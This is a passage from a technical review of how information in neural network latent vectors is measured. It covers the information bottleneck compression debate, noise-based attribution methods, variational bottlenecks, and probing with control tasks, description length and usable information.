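With weak noise, the neuron first gains information as w grows and then compresses it. At w = 0.5, an observer can distinguish all four outputs, which gives 2 bits. At w = 1, the outputs for −3 and −1 are only 0.003 apart, much less than the noise, so they form one cluster and three clusters remain. At w = 3, the output for 1 joins that cluster. The information is then 0.8 bits, less than the 1 bit that two equally likely clusters would give, because one cluster contains three of the four inputs.

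With strong noise, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 are hard to tell apart from the start, so little information is lost when they merge. The main detectable change is the growing gap between the two classes, and the information keeps rising. Both columns use the same neuron, weights and task, so whether training appears to compress information depends on the noise level.

The same thing happened in the full tanh network. At σ = 0.005, it classified 97% of test patterns correctly, and its estimated information rose and then fell. In the layer with three neurons, the estimate rose until epoch 28, while the vectors for different inputs moved apart. From about epoch 80 it fell as vectors of the same class clustered, and tanh later pushed the clusters into opposite corners of a cube. When Goldfeld and colleagues doubled the noise to 0.01, accuracy stayed at 97% and the vectors still clustered, but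 compression was "very mild" because the stronger noise had blurred the differences within each class before the clusters tightened.

Further experiments supported the link between compression and clustering. Keeping the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they roughly preserved distances, prevented tight clusters and removed the compression, apart from some early fluctuations. The constrained network was slightly more accurate on new data, at 98%, which is further evidence that good performance doesn't require compression. The results also show that saturation, the explanation given by Saxe and colleagues, is not the only possible cause of compression. A linear version of the network compressed when it projected its inputs onto fewer dimensions, and so did a small example with leaky ReLU, which has a gentle slope for negative numbers and never saturates.

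Binned entropy rises and falls with clustering in a similar way, because vectors occupy many combinations of bins when they spread out and few when they gather. The measurements by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore tracked a real change in the geometry of the vectors rather than a loss of mutual information. In larger networks, binning can miss clustering altogether. For an MNIST network with 128 neurons in its third layer, even two bins per neuron allow 2¹²⁸ combinations. Almost every image had its own, and the binned entropy of every layer stayed close to its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues could see clustering only by examining single neurons or measuring the distances between vectors.

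### Noise in the network and noise in the measurement

Saxe and colleagues also computed information by adding noise to vectors after the network had produced them. They used this noise only for measurement, so it never reached the later layers. Goldfeld and colleagues require intrinsic noise, which is part of the network and affects its training.

An example from Saxe and colleagues shows why the difference matters. A linear network multiplies its input by w₁ to get a hidden value, and multiplies that by w₂ to get its output. If w₁ shrinks by some factor and w₂ grows by the same factor, the output does not change. Suppose the input is Gaussian with variance 1, and an experimenter adds noise of variance 1 to the hidden value. The information is then ½ log₂(1 + w₁²), by the capacity formula.

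| w₁ | w₂ | Output for input x | Measured information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | x | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | x | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x | 3.33 |

All three networks compute the same function, but the measured information differs by a factor of more than 400 because the hidden values differ in scale.

If the noise is intrinsic, the three networks are no longer equivalent. The later weight multiplies the noise as well as the signal, so the network with w₁ = 0.1 produces a much noisier output than the one with w₁ = 10. Training can counter this by making the hidden value larger. The scale then affects the network's performance, and the measured information describes a channel that the network uses.

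Intrinsic noise also preserves the rule that information cannot increase from one layer to the next. Noise added only for measurement can make information appear to increase, because the later layer receives the clean vector from the earlier one and can separate inputs that looked indistinguishable in the experimenter's noisy copy of that vector.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call it ill-advised to evaluate mutual information in deterministic networks by binning or adding noise. They argue that the resulting numbers reflect the estimator and the dataset more than the true mutual information. Their objection applies to any attempt to use a noise-robustness test on an ordinary trained language model to calculate how much information its vectors hold. The noise in such a test passes through the later layers, unlike the noise Saxe and colleagues used for measurement, but the network was not trained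 with it.

Even when the noise is intrinsic to the network, the experimenter still has to set σ. Goldfeld and colleagues suggest choosing the level that gives the best performance on held-out data, which would tie it to the task. In practice, they sometimes chose a higher level because the estimator needs fewer samples when the noise is stronger, so the reported number of bits partly reflects the limits of the estimator. A more basic difficulty is that the noisy network is a substitute for the deterministic one that people use, and I(X;T) is meaningful only for the substitute, even if the two have similar vectors and accuracy. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy list other ways to make the quantity meaningful, such as adding noise to the weights or using a different measure of information, but they consider it unclear how to connect the theory to the deterministic networks used in practice.

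### Dropout, rounding and larger networks

Some networks already contain a source of randomness, such as dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training. In the MNIST experiment, dropout reduced the average number of errors from 50 to 39. But it does not solve the measurement problem, because in a tanh network a single coordinate that survives dropout usually still identifies the input if an observer can read it with full precision. Practitioners also normally switch dropout off after training, as Goldfeld and colleagues did, which makes the network deterministic again.

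Rounding can also be built into a network. If a quantised network (one that stores its activations at low precision) allowed only 30 values per neuron, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's calculation would give the exact information in its vectors. The bins would be part of the network, and later layers could not use any finer detail. The objection to their measurement is that their network had no such limit.

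Later studies have not settled whether training generally compresses information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reprints a version of the original paper whose abstract still describes a fast fitting phase followed by slow compression in each layer. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on MNIST, contrary to Saxe and colleagues' finding. Its estimates rely on variational inference, which uses a simpler distribution to approximate one that is too hard to compute. Its network was also deeper than the original paper's, so the disagreement could come from the estimator, the network or both.

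Information in large layers is difficult to estimate, so *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) trains one encoder to summarise the input and another to summarise the layer's output, each in four numbers, and then estimates the mutual information between the summaries. Like Goldfeld and colleagues' method, this requires noise in the layers. The paper's classification network showed no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary between layers. The first switch from fitting to compression coincided with a faster fall in the training loss, whereas Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described compression as starting only once the training error was small.

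Reducing a layer to four numbers avoids much of the exponential growth in the number of samples needed. But two summaries may share much less information than the original vectors do if the encoders discard something important, and they can't share more. A flat curve could therefore mean that the layer's information stayed constant, or that the summaries left out the part that changed.

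## Learning how much noise each feature can bear

A noise-robustness test usually adds the same amount of noise to every coordinate. The most sensitive coordinates then determine how much noise the network can withstand, and the result depends little on the others. Several methods instead fit a separate noise level to each word, pixel or coordinate. Some add as much noise as possible while keeping a latent vector nearly unchanged. Others let through as little information as possible while keeping the network's answer correct.

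*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) states the first version as a constrained problem:

maximise H(X′) subject to ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² ≤ τ.

Here x is an input, x′ is a noisy copy of it, H(X′) is the entropy of the noisy copies, f(x) is the latent vector and τ is the tolerance. If the noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, with standard deviation σᵢ on coordinate i, then H(X′) is the sum over all coordinates of log₂ σᵢ + ½ log₂(2πe).

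Suppose a latent vector has a single coordinate, f = 4x₁ + x₂, and the tolerance applies to its average squared change, 16σ₁² + σ₂². The entropy of the noise is highest when the noise on each input accounts for half the tolerance.

| Tolerance τ | σ₁ | σ₂ | Entropy of noisy x₁ (bits) | Entropy of noisy x₂ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.1 | −3.27 | −1.27 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −2.27 | −0.27 |

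The second input can bear four times as much noise as the first, so its entropy is 2 bits higher, and f records it 2 bits less precisely. If both inputs received equal noise, the standard deviation could not exceed about 0.034 for the lower tolerance, and the test would not reveal this difference. The entropies are negative because differential entropy depends on the variable's units.

In these methods, high noise tolerance means that the latent vector holds *little* information about an input. Someone who takes robustness as a sign of rich content would draw the opposite conclusion from the same result.

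### Noise on words

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to language in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*. To measure how much information about each word a latent vector S retains, they start from I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S), treat H(X) as a constant, and estimate H(X|S), the information the vector discards, in five steps.

1. Represent each word by its embedding, the list of K numbers that the network uses for it.
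2. Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, with a separate standard deviation σᵢ for each word but the same one for all K numbers of that word.
3. Run the frozen network and measure the average squared change in the latent vector, divided by the vector's normal variance.
4. Adjust the noise to minimise −Σ log σᵢ + (1/Kλ) × (relative change), where λ sets how much change is acceptable.
5. Report K log σᵢ + (K/2) log(2πe) as the information discarded about word i.

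In the fifth step, Guan and colleagues assume that the words are independent of one another once the latent vector is known. They also assume that the probability of a noisy sentence, given the latent vector, falls off like a bell curve as the vector moves away from its original position.

Guan and colleagues first tested the method on a network that had learned to reverse four-letter strings, where the relevant letters at each step are known. The learned noise levels showed a clear reversal pattern. The researchers then compared four kinds of network on sentiment, grammar and paraphrase tasks: BERT (a language model pretrained on large amounts of text), a smaller transformer without pretraining, an LSTM (which reads words in sequence and carries a memory forward) and a convolutional network. In all but the convolutional network, information about the words declined from layer to layer. In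 one film review, BERT discarded words such as "to" and "it" first and kept "charm" and "memorable" to the end.

These patterns are plausible, but the evidence is mostly heatmaps for individual sentences, which Guan and colleagues compared by eye with those of other methods. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, criticise the lack of a quantitative evaluation. Comparing networks is also a problem because their embeddings differ. H(X) is constant only within one network, so equal noise levels in two networks need not mean equal information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, nevertheless built a visual tool around a related measure of how each layer maintains information about words.

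### Noise on pixels

In *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) learn a noise level for each pixel of an image and call the resulting entropy strict information discarding (SID). Latent vectors differ in scale between layers, so a fixed tolerance would not treat layers equally. They therefore first add noise of variance 0.01 to every pixel and measure the average squared distance the latent vector moves. They then let the learned noise produce 1.5 times that squared distance.

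This makes the measure independent of arbitrary scale. When Ma and colleagues divided the weights of one layer by four and multiplied those of the next by four, the network's output and SID stayed the same. The rescaling did alter measures that rely on gradients, which describe how steeply an output responds to small changes.

However, the normalisation also removes differences that matter for information content. For example, one layer might copy an image while another outputs only the sum of its pixels. Each layer responds equally to every pixel, so the learned noise has a variance of 0.015 on each pixel in both cases. SID is therefore −0.98 bits per pixel for both, even though the second layer keeps only one number. SID doesn't reflect this difference because the noise is independent across pixels, so it cannot raise one pixel and lower another by the same amount, which would leave the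 sum unchanged.

Ma and colleagues also use the sum as an example, to show why they need a second measure besides SID. This measure, reconstruction uncertainty, describes which pixels a decoder can recover from the latent vector, whereas SID describes which pixels affect it. To compute reconstruction uncertainty, they train a decoder to reproduce the image, feed noisy images through the network, and convert the squared error at each pixel into an entropy. A decoder that receives only the sum cannot recover any individual pixel well. Conversely, a decoder can often recover a pixel that the layer ignored, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

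They measured nine networks trained on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) or on pictures of birds (CUB200-2011). Six were classifiers and three were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. As a check, they gave several classifiers an extra block that squeezed the data through eight channels, and the discarding rose sharply there, as it should. But classifiers and autoencoders had similar SID values. This makes sense if SID measures which pixels influence a layer, but it would be odd if SID measured lost content, since an autoencoder has to preserve the picture.

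Ma and colleagues relate their measures to I(X;T) only within a small neighbourhood of a single input. They interpret high SID as a possible sign of robustness. When pruning lowered a network's SID, they suggested that the smaller network might be more sensitive to noise. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) later used the same pixel entropies as a first step towards counting the "knowledge points" in a network.

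### A bottleneck inside a trained network

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add noise to the latent vector itself, and the noise passes on to the later layers. Their aim is attribution, which means scoring each part of an input by its importance for the network's answer. They replace each feature R of a chosen layer with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. For each image, an optimiser adjusts the λ values to minimise the classification error plus β times the information passed. The network's weights stay fixed.

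The information I(R;Z) depends on the overall distribution of Z, which is too hard to compute. Schulz and colleagues replace that distribution with a Gaussian Q that has the mean and variance of R and treats the features as independent. They compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Z, given R, from Q. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode values from one distribution with a code designed for another. Averaged over images, the computed divergence equals I(R;Z) plus the KL divergence between the true distribution of Z and Q. The second term is never negative, so the average is an upper bound on I(R;Z).

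The bound can be fairly tight for a single feature but very loose for many. If R is Gaussian and λ = 0.5, the signal and the noise are equally strong, and the capacity formula gives 0.5 bits, compared with a bound of 0.64 bits. If 100 features are copies of one another, each with its own noise, the bound rises to 64 bits, but the true information is only 3.3 bits. Neighbouring features in an image network are often strongly correlated, so the bound summed over a region could be far too high.

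Schulz and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard image classifiers, against ten baselines. In one test, they took images with a box marked around the object and measured what share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. For ResNet-50, the share was 62%, compared with 47% for the best earlier method. In another test, they covered parts of the image in order of importance and recorded how fast the classification score fell. Their method beat the others in three of the four versions of this test and narrowly lost in the fourth.

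These results support the ranking of regions, but they can't validate the number of bits. If every score were ten times as large, the ranking and the results of both tests would be the same. So would the result of the third test, which uses a correlation.

Jiang and colleagues inserted the same bottleneck after the ninth of BERT's 12 layers. They deleted the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell. For film reviews it fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients, a common attribution method. For news articles it fell by 0.029, slightly less than the 0.036 for integrated gradients. The bottleneck's position also affected the quality of the scores. Layers 1, 8 and 9 worked best for the film reviews.

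### What the bits are relative to

Schulz and colleagues argue that measuring attribution in bits gives it an "absolute frame of reference", so researchers can compare scores across models and inputs. The main objection is that the number of bits depends on the family of noise and on how much change in the output the researcher accepts. Schulz and colleagues' own results for ResNet-50, for which they chose β in multiples of 1/k (where k is the number of features), illustrate this dependence.

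| β × k | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported information per feature | 3.174 | 0.525 | 0.248 | 0.098 | 0.019 |
| Correct first guesses (%) | 100 | 96.3 | 100 | 98.4 | 42.7 |

Between the first setting and the fourth, the reported information falls by a factor of 32, but accuracy hardly changes. None of these values is uniquely "the" information in the layer. The most useful is the smallest one that preserves accuracy, because it comes closest to how little information is enough. It is still only an upper bound for one kind of noise.

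In the table, ResNet-50 without the bottleneck is right only 76% of the time. The optimiser, however, is given the correct class, so it can suppress features that point to other classes. The scores therefore describe what is sufficient for the correct answer, rather than what the unmodified network uses. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use a region with a score of zero when there is no noise, even though the region is unnecessary for the prediction.

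The choice of tolerance matters just as much in Guan and colleagues' method. If the noise is small enough for the network to respond almost linearly, doubling λ multiplies every σᵢ by √2 and adds K/2 bits to every word's entropy. For the 768-number embeddings in one of their networks, each word's entropy rises by 384 bits even though the network and the sentence stay the same.

Comparisons within one scheme can still hold when these choices change. In the example with two inputs, quadrupling the tolerance added 1 bit to both entropies and left the difference at 2 bits. The ResNet-50 results also support this, since the heatmaps for β = 0.1/k and β = 1/k looked similar. The reported information fell by 60% from β = 1/k to β = 10/k, but the scores in the covering test were almost identical.

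This reply is convincing for ranking features within one layer. It is weaker for comparing layers, because the researcher must also decide what counts as equal tolerance in each. Ma and colleagues' normalisation is a reasonable choice, but the example of the copied image and the sum shows that it can give equal scores to layers with very different content. The reply does not answer the objection for absolute totals.

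### Training with a price on information

Measuring information in bits is more meaningful if the noise is part of the network from the start, as in the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues. A network can also learn the noise level during training, with a penalty for every bit it transmits.

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, train an encoder that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate. The network draws the latent vector Z at random from these distributions, and a decoder predicts the label from it. The training loss is the prediction error plus β times the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For one coordinate, this divergence in nats is

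½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input has zero penalty and carries no information. One with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 nats, or about 1.18 bits. The penalty rises as the mean moves away from zero or the noise shrinks, so training favors precision only where it improves the network's predictions. Averaged over inputs, the penalty is again an upper bound on I(X;Z). If β is close to zero, the penalty barely affects training, and the learned noise tends to vanish.

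Alemi and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits with 256 latent coordinates. Their best network misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Error rates were lowest when the bound was between about 10 and 100 bits. They rose sharply when β exceeded about 0.01, where the information had fallen below log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

That threshold is a useful check on the absolute scale, because distinguishing ten equally common digits without error requires 3.32 bits. If the upper bound is below this value, the vector cannot contain enough information to do so. The bounds of 10 to 100 bits are above it, so they don't establish whether the vector contains enough.

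*Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016) multiplies each activation by noise instead of adding noise to it. The network learns how strong the noise should be for each activation and each input. Ordinary dropout is the special case in which every multiplier is 0 or 1. A KL term again penalizes the information that passes from the input to the latent vector.

Achille and Soatto also explain that if the reference distribution treats the coordinates as independent and otherwise fits them as well as possible, the KL term equals I(X;Z) plus the total correlation, a measure of how much the coordinates repeat one another. The term therefore counts a fact twice if the network encodes it in two coordinates. This encourages the network to separate different facts, which may be desirable in training, but the KL term overstates the information whenever the coordinates remain correlated. Achille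 and Soatto also note that when the noise is restricted to one family, the resulting vectors are not guaranteed to be optimal.

### A fixed budget in a language model

Recent work applies these bottlenecks to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using retrieved documents. Teng (2026) reports in *GRIP* that a 2025 method called Swin-VIB uses variational bottlenecks to regulate how strongly the retrieved evidence is compressed when it conflicts with what the model already knows. GRIP uses a fixed noise level and trains the network to work within it. Teng is concerned that models rely too heavily on the question and neglect the documents, so GRIP gives the model full access to the question but sends the evidence through a very narrow channel.

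At each of two reasoning steps, GRIP extracts a short passage from a document, averages its embeddings and reduces the result to four numbers. It adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each number and passes them to Llama-3-8B, an open language model, as one special token. Teng gives a budget of about 2 to 4 bits per step, based on the capacity formula and a signal power of about 1. If this is the power of each number, the SNR is 1 and the limit is

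(4/2) × log₂(1 + 1) = 2 bits.

The stated setting therefore gives the lower end of the range. A budget of 4 bits would require a signal power of 3. If the power of 1 were instead the total for all four numbers, the SNR would be 0.25 and the limit would be 0.64 bits. The two steps together could transmit 4 bits at an SNR of 1, but Teng gives the range for a single step.

The 2-bit budget also covers only the special token at a single step, not all the evidence that reaches the model. After each step, the model receives the extracted passage as ordinary text, about 11 tokens on average, and can use it in the next step. Removing this text lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

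In this design, the restriction seems to help. GRIP answered 76.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 69.3% for a control that received the same kind of passage only as text. Accuracy fell to 74.0% without the noise, to 74.2% with two numbers instead of four, and to 72.8% with sixteen. When Teng replaced the token's content with that of randomly chosen examples, accuracy dropped by 35.3 points. The model clearly depends on the token, but the size of the drop does not show how many bits the token carries, because a token from the wrong example can push the model toward a wrong answer.

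## Probes, usable information and sample-based estimators

A channel's capacity limits how many bits a latent vector could carry. The most direct way to show that the vector does carry information is to decode it. If a decoder can identify from the vector alone which of four equally likely pictures the network received, the vector holds 2 bits about the picture. This method needs no noise, so it requires no choice of σ and applies to deterministic networks as they are. A decoder may miss some of the information, so its performance on new data gives only an estimated lower bound on how much the vector holds.

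### What a probe's loss proves

The usual decoder is a probe. To measure what information latent vectors T hold about a property Y, such as a word's part of speech, a researcher takes three steps.

1. Run the frozen network on many labelled inputs and record the latent vectors.
2. Train a small classifier that turns each vector t into a probability q(y|t) for every possible label y.
3. Measure the classifier's cross-entropy loss on new inputs, which is the average of −log₂ q(y|t) for the correct labels.

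The expected loss equals H(Y|T), the remaining uncertainty about the label, plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. The divergence is never negative, so

I(Y;T) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) ≥ H(Y) − loss.

With 16 equally likely labels, H(Y) is 4 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.7 bits therefore shows that the vector holds at least 3.3 bits of information about the label, apart from sampling error. A better probe would raise this lower bound.

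If researchers report only a probe's accuracy, Fano's inequality converts it into bits. Suppose the probe chooses among M labels and is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows its guess needs on average at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits to learn whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, they need at most log₂(M − 1) more bits to identify the correct label among the others. Therefore

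H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1).

If a probe reaches 90% accuracy on 16 equally likely labels, the right-hand side is 0.47 + 0.1 × 3.91 = 0.86 bits, so the vector holds at least 4 − 0.86 = 3.14 bits of information about the label.

| Accuracy with 16 equally likely labels (%) | 6.25 | 50 | 90 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum information about the label (bits) | 0 | 1.05 | 3.14 | 3.88 |

If the labels are not equally likely, the same accuracy can imply much less information. Suppose there are two labels and 90% of the examples have the first one. A probe that always chooses this label is right 90% of the time, but H(Y) is only 0.47 bits, and Fano's inequality correctly gives a lower bound of zero on the information about the label.

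The loss can give a weaker bound than the accuracy if the probe is overconfident. Suppose a probe picks the correct one of 16 labels 90% of the time, but always assigns a probability of 0.9999 to its pick and divides the rest evenly among the other 15. Its loss is 1.72 bits, which gives a lower bound of only 2.28 bits of information, compared with 3.14 from its accuracy.

Both bounds concern only the chosen property. The result for a yes-or-no property can't exceed 1 bit, even if the vector holds thousands. Adding up the results for several properties counts any information they share more than once.

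### The objection that the probe learns the task

The pixels of a photograph contain everything needed to tell whether it shows a cat, and a powerful classifier can learn to do so. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a latent vector preserves its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can likewise learn any task from it. The lower bound on I(Y;T) is still correct, but we may learn nothing from it about what the network has done with the input.

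Hewitt and Liang propose checking probes with control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers.

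| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one memorises arbitrary tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4 points.

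Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same design to part-of-speech tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the property, but says that low selectivity leaves the question open.

Selectivity does not measure information, however. A random tag depends only on the word, so any vector that identifies the word also determines its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that uses prompts instead of a conventional probe. The method scored 74.48% on the random tags, which made it look like the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that success on a control task can come only from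 the probe.

A more recent control avoids this difficulty. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on latent vectors from chains of reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether "patching" a vector, or copying it into another run of the model, will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among vectors from the same position, so that only a vector's position could help to predict its label. They scored the probes by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. These vectors therefore contain information about success beyond their position, though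 AUC doesn't express it in bits.

### Description length and the case for strong probes

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of learning in the measurement. They imagine a sender who knows the latent vectors and their labels, and a receiver who knows only the vectors. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. They call one version of this scheme online coding.

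1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at a fixed cost of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until the receiver has every label.

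The total is the description length, which is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. Subtracting the average description length from H(Y) gives another lower bound on the mutual information, because no code can have an average length below H(Y|T). The other version, variational coding, directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with about 950,000 training words and a probe with two hidden layers.

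| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online description length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 1, the real tags took about 0.1 bits per word to transmit and the random tags just over 0.5, compared with 5.5 bits without a probe. Accuracy differed much less. In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags still took more bits to transmit. Variational coding gave similar results, with 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones in layer 1. Voita and Titov also found that description length was more stable than accuracy across ten probe designs.

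Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2 for representing parts of speech, whereas selectivity ranks layer 2 higher. The measures disagree because selectivity penalises a layer if the probe can easily identify individual words from it, and the description length of the real tags doesn't. Description length also depends on the size of the dataset. The early labels are badly predicted and take more bits to encode. With more examples, those extra bits are averaged over more labels, so the average number of bits per label falls even though the vectors stay the same.

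In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) respond to the objection differently, arguing that researchers who want to estimate I(Y;T) should use the best probe they can find, because a weaker one only loosens the bound. They also criticise control tasks for being unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal model memorises each word's tag.

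As a baseline, they process the vector T instead of changing the labels Y. Their control function c can be any fixed function of the vector. For example, it might keep the word's identity and discard its context. Processing can't add information, so I(Y;T) ≥ I(Y;c(T)), and the difference is the information about the labels that c discards. This difference is well defined even if the probe is very powerful.

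In practice, the context's contribution is estimated by subtracting the loss of a probe on the full vector T from the loss of a probe on the word alone, c(T). *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the error in this estimate is the difference between the two probes' excess losses. Suppose the true uncertainties are 0.3 bits with the full vector and 0.5 bits with the word alone, so the context contributes 0.2 bits. If the probes' losses are 0.45 and 0.55 bits, the estimate is only 0.1 bits. Each loss gives a lower bound on the corresponding mutual information, but the difference between the losses is not a bound on the context's contribution.

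### Information for a given decoder

The disagreement over strong and weak probes largely disappears if the decoder is part of the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. An encrypted message can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but be of no use to someone who can't decrypt it. Their definition therefore specifies a family of decoders V, such as all linear probes:

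I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

H_V(Y|T) is the lowest average loss that a decoder in V can achieve when given the vector, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without the vector. The usable information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T). Xu and colleagues show that it equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder. Under certain restrictions, it becomes a measure based on R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

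Suppose a latent vector T has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and Y is whether their signs match. The vector determines Y, so I(Y;T) is 1 bit. No linear probe can do better than guessing, so the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates, the product is +1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't. A linear probe can then predict Y from the product, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

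Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, although mutual information can't. Usable information can therefore describe how a deterministic network makes a property easier to read, even when I(Y;T) is the same at every layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare latent vectors and notes that it depends on direction, so T may provide much more usable information about Y than Y does about T. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) defines usable information for a single example, where it can be negative if the decoder would have predicted better without the input.

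Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object that usable information can depend on arbitrary units. Let Y = a(X + N), where X and N are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. For a linear decoder predicting Y from X and scored by squared error, the usable information is a², so rescaling Y can give it any positive value. The mutual information is 0.5 bits for every nonzero a. The problem arises because this family of decoders cannot adjust the width of its predictions. A linear decoder that also fits the variance of its errors would give 0.5 bits too. The objection doesn't affect probes for categories such as parts of speech, which have no scale.

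The choice of V affects the result, much as the choice of σ does for added noise, but V has a clearer meaning because it specifies what is supposed to read the vector. If the question is what the rest of the network could use, a linear probe may be too weak, and a probe much more powerful than the remaining layers would be too strong. Even a well-chosen V shows only what those layers could read. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite evidence that probes can find features a model does not use for its task.

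### Erasing part of a vector with noise

*Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) combines noise with probes, using noise to erase part of an embedding and a probe to measure what remains. It distinguishes two places where an embedding could store a property: its norm (the vector's length) and its dimensions (the coordinate values, which determine the vector's direction).

To erase the norm, they rescaled each vector to a random length within the range found in the data. To erase the dimensions, they replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. After each change, they trained a new probe. They repeated every experiment 50 times and used 99% confidence intervals to decide whether two scores differed.

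The table shows two of their tests, scored by AUC. In one, the probe used BERT's vectors to detect whether a sentence had two neighbouring words swapped. In the other, it predicted the length of a sentence from GloVe vectors, which are the same for a given word in every context.

| Vectors | Swapped words (BERT) | Sentence length (GloVe) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| Random norm | 0.937 | 0.938 |
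| Random dimensions | 0.556 | 0.548 |
| Both random | 0.497 | 0.500 |

When the dimensions were random, the probe could use only the norm, and both scores were still slightly but clearly better than chance. They fell to chance when the norm was random too, so the norm contains some information about each property. But when Klubička and Kelleher erased only the norm, the score for swapped words hardly changed, because the probe could get almost all the same information from the dimensions.

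If they had looked only at the damage from erasing the norm, they could easily have concluded that the norm held no information about swapped words. A noise-robustness test has the same limitation. A network may tolerate noise in part of a vector because that part holds no information, or because its information is also available elsewhere.

Unlike a noise-robustness test, Probing with Noise replaces a component completely instead of increasing the noise step by step, and it trains a new decoder for the altered vectors, so a lower score is more likely to mean that information is gone. The method locates information but does not measure it in bits. Klubička and Kelleher used only one type of probe and averaged the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, so other choices might give different results. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) later applied the same kinds of noise to embeddings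 of idioms.

### Estimators that need no labels

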